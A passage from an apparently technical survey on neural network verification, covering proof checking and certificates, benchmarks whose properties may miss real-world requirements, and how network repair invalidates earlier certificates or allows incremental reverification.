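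*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates (2025)* proposes storing the multipliers as fractions so a checker can use exact arithmetic. It also covers the individual steps of bound propagation, which the fastest verifiers rely on.

Marabou produces proofs, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge (2025)* points out. Researchers have since built a formally verified checker for neural network proofs. Proof size is still a problem, because a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (2025)*. *PICID (2025)* uses proofs to speed up the search by learning which combinations of neuron modes the verifier can rule out in later cases.

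General-purpose solvers have the same problem. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026) presented verified checkers built by AI agents and an extension that makes the solver z3 write out its proofs. If z3 can't justify a step, it marks a hole in the proof. The checker certifies a result only if it verifies every step the result depends on.

Such checks are not yet routine for neural networks, and Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs in the competition a longer-term goal. Checking a proof would catch most verifier bugs, but the proof would still apply only to exact arithmetic unless it also covered rounding.

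### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

A small box around an image of a 7 doesn't contain all images of a 7, or even most photographs of the same one. Some competition benchmarks try to describe realistic changes instead. MetaRoom's input set covers what a camera captures as it moves slightly through a room. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the set lets each pixel vary independently within its range, so it also contains images that no camera could take.

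In the distribution-shift benchmark, a second network slants a handwritten digit by a variable amount, and the verifier analyses both networks together. Six tools decided all 72 properties and found that 64 held. Slanting is a more natural kind of change than a pixel box covers, but the proof covers only the slants that the second network produces. If those are unrealistic, the proof may not apply to real handwriting.

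For text, the safeNLP benchmark draws a box around the numerical representations of several rewordings of a sentence. Of its 1,080 properties, 418 hold and 662 don't. A counterexample in such a box may not correspond to any sentence, just as some hidden features of guardrail classifiers can't be produced by any input.

The condition on the output can also be too weak. In a benchmark for YOLO, an object detector, a property holds if at least one detection still identifies the original object. A detector could pass even if it also reported several objects that weren't there.

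Repair tools likewise take the wanted label as given. In the first section, a point repair changed the constant in yB to -1.9, which gave label B to one input and a strip of its neighbours. If someone had listed B by mistake, the guarantee would still have held. A repair that generalises well makes such a mistake worse because it spreads the wrong label to similar inputs. Point repairs often use only 50 to 100 images, so a second person can easily check the labels before the repair.

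### Why old certificates lapse

A repair certificate covers only the listed points or regions, and the repair also changes the network that earlier certificates were about.

The original small network provably gives label A everywhere in the square. The change to -1.9 achieves the repair but removes this guarantee. The lower bound on A's margin over B falls from 1.5 - x1 to -0.1 - x1, which is negative on more than half of the square.

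The change affects only yB, so the bounds on h1 and h2 still hold, and so does the proof that A beats C. In general, changing a layer can invalidate the bounds on that layer and later ones, but not on earlier ones. Repairing the last layer therefore preserves most of the bounds. ProRepair retrains the feature extractor, so a verifier has to recompute nearly all of them.

A certificate can also remain valid after the network changes if the change lowers the margin by less than its proved minimum. The original bound on A's margin over B never falls below 0.5. Raising the constant in yB from -3.5 to -3.1 lowers the margin by exactly 0.4 everywhere, which leaves at least 0.1, so the label remains proved without a new bound calculation.

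For larger changes, incremental verification tries to reuse the old proof. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, do this for networks that have been compressed by rounding their weights or removing neurons. Their method has three steps:

1. While verifying the original network, record each combination of neuron modes that rules out a counterexample.
2. Remove every condition that isn't needed for the contradiction. What remains is called a minimal unsat core.
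3. Check whether each core still gives a contradiction in the new network. If it does, skip all cases that contain it.

Suppose a verifier splits on both neurons of the small network when the constant in yB is -2.5, which gives four cases. In the two cases with z1 ≤ 0, the mode of the second neuron doesn't matter, so both reduce to the core "z1 ≤ 0". If the constant then changes to -2.3, A's margin over B is still at least 0.3 in this core, and one check settles both cases.

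Li and Li report high reuse and significant speedups on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks. They didn't test repaired networks, but the third step works for any change of weights that keeps the neurons in place. It is likely to save the most time when the change is small. If many cores no longer give a contradiction, the verifier has to search those cases again. Removing neurons can also make some of the old cases meaningless.

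For small networks, rerunning every proof may be easier than using incremental methods. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 ACAS Xu proofs. Incremental methods matter more when the original proof took hours or days. In either case, the owner has to keep a list of all the properties proved, because a repair tool protects only those it receives as constraints.
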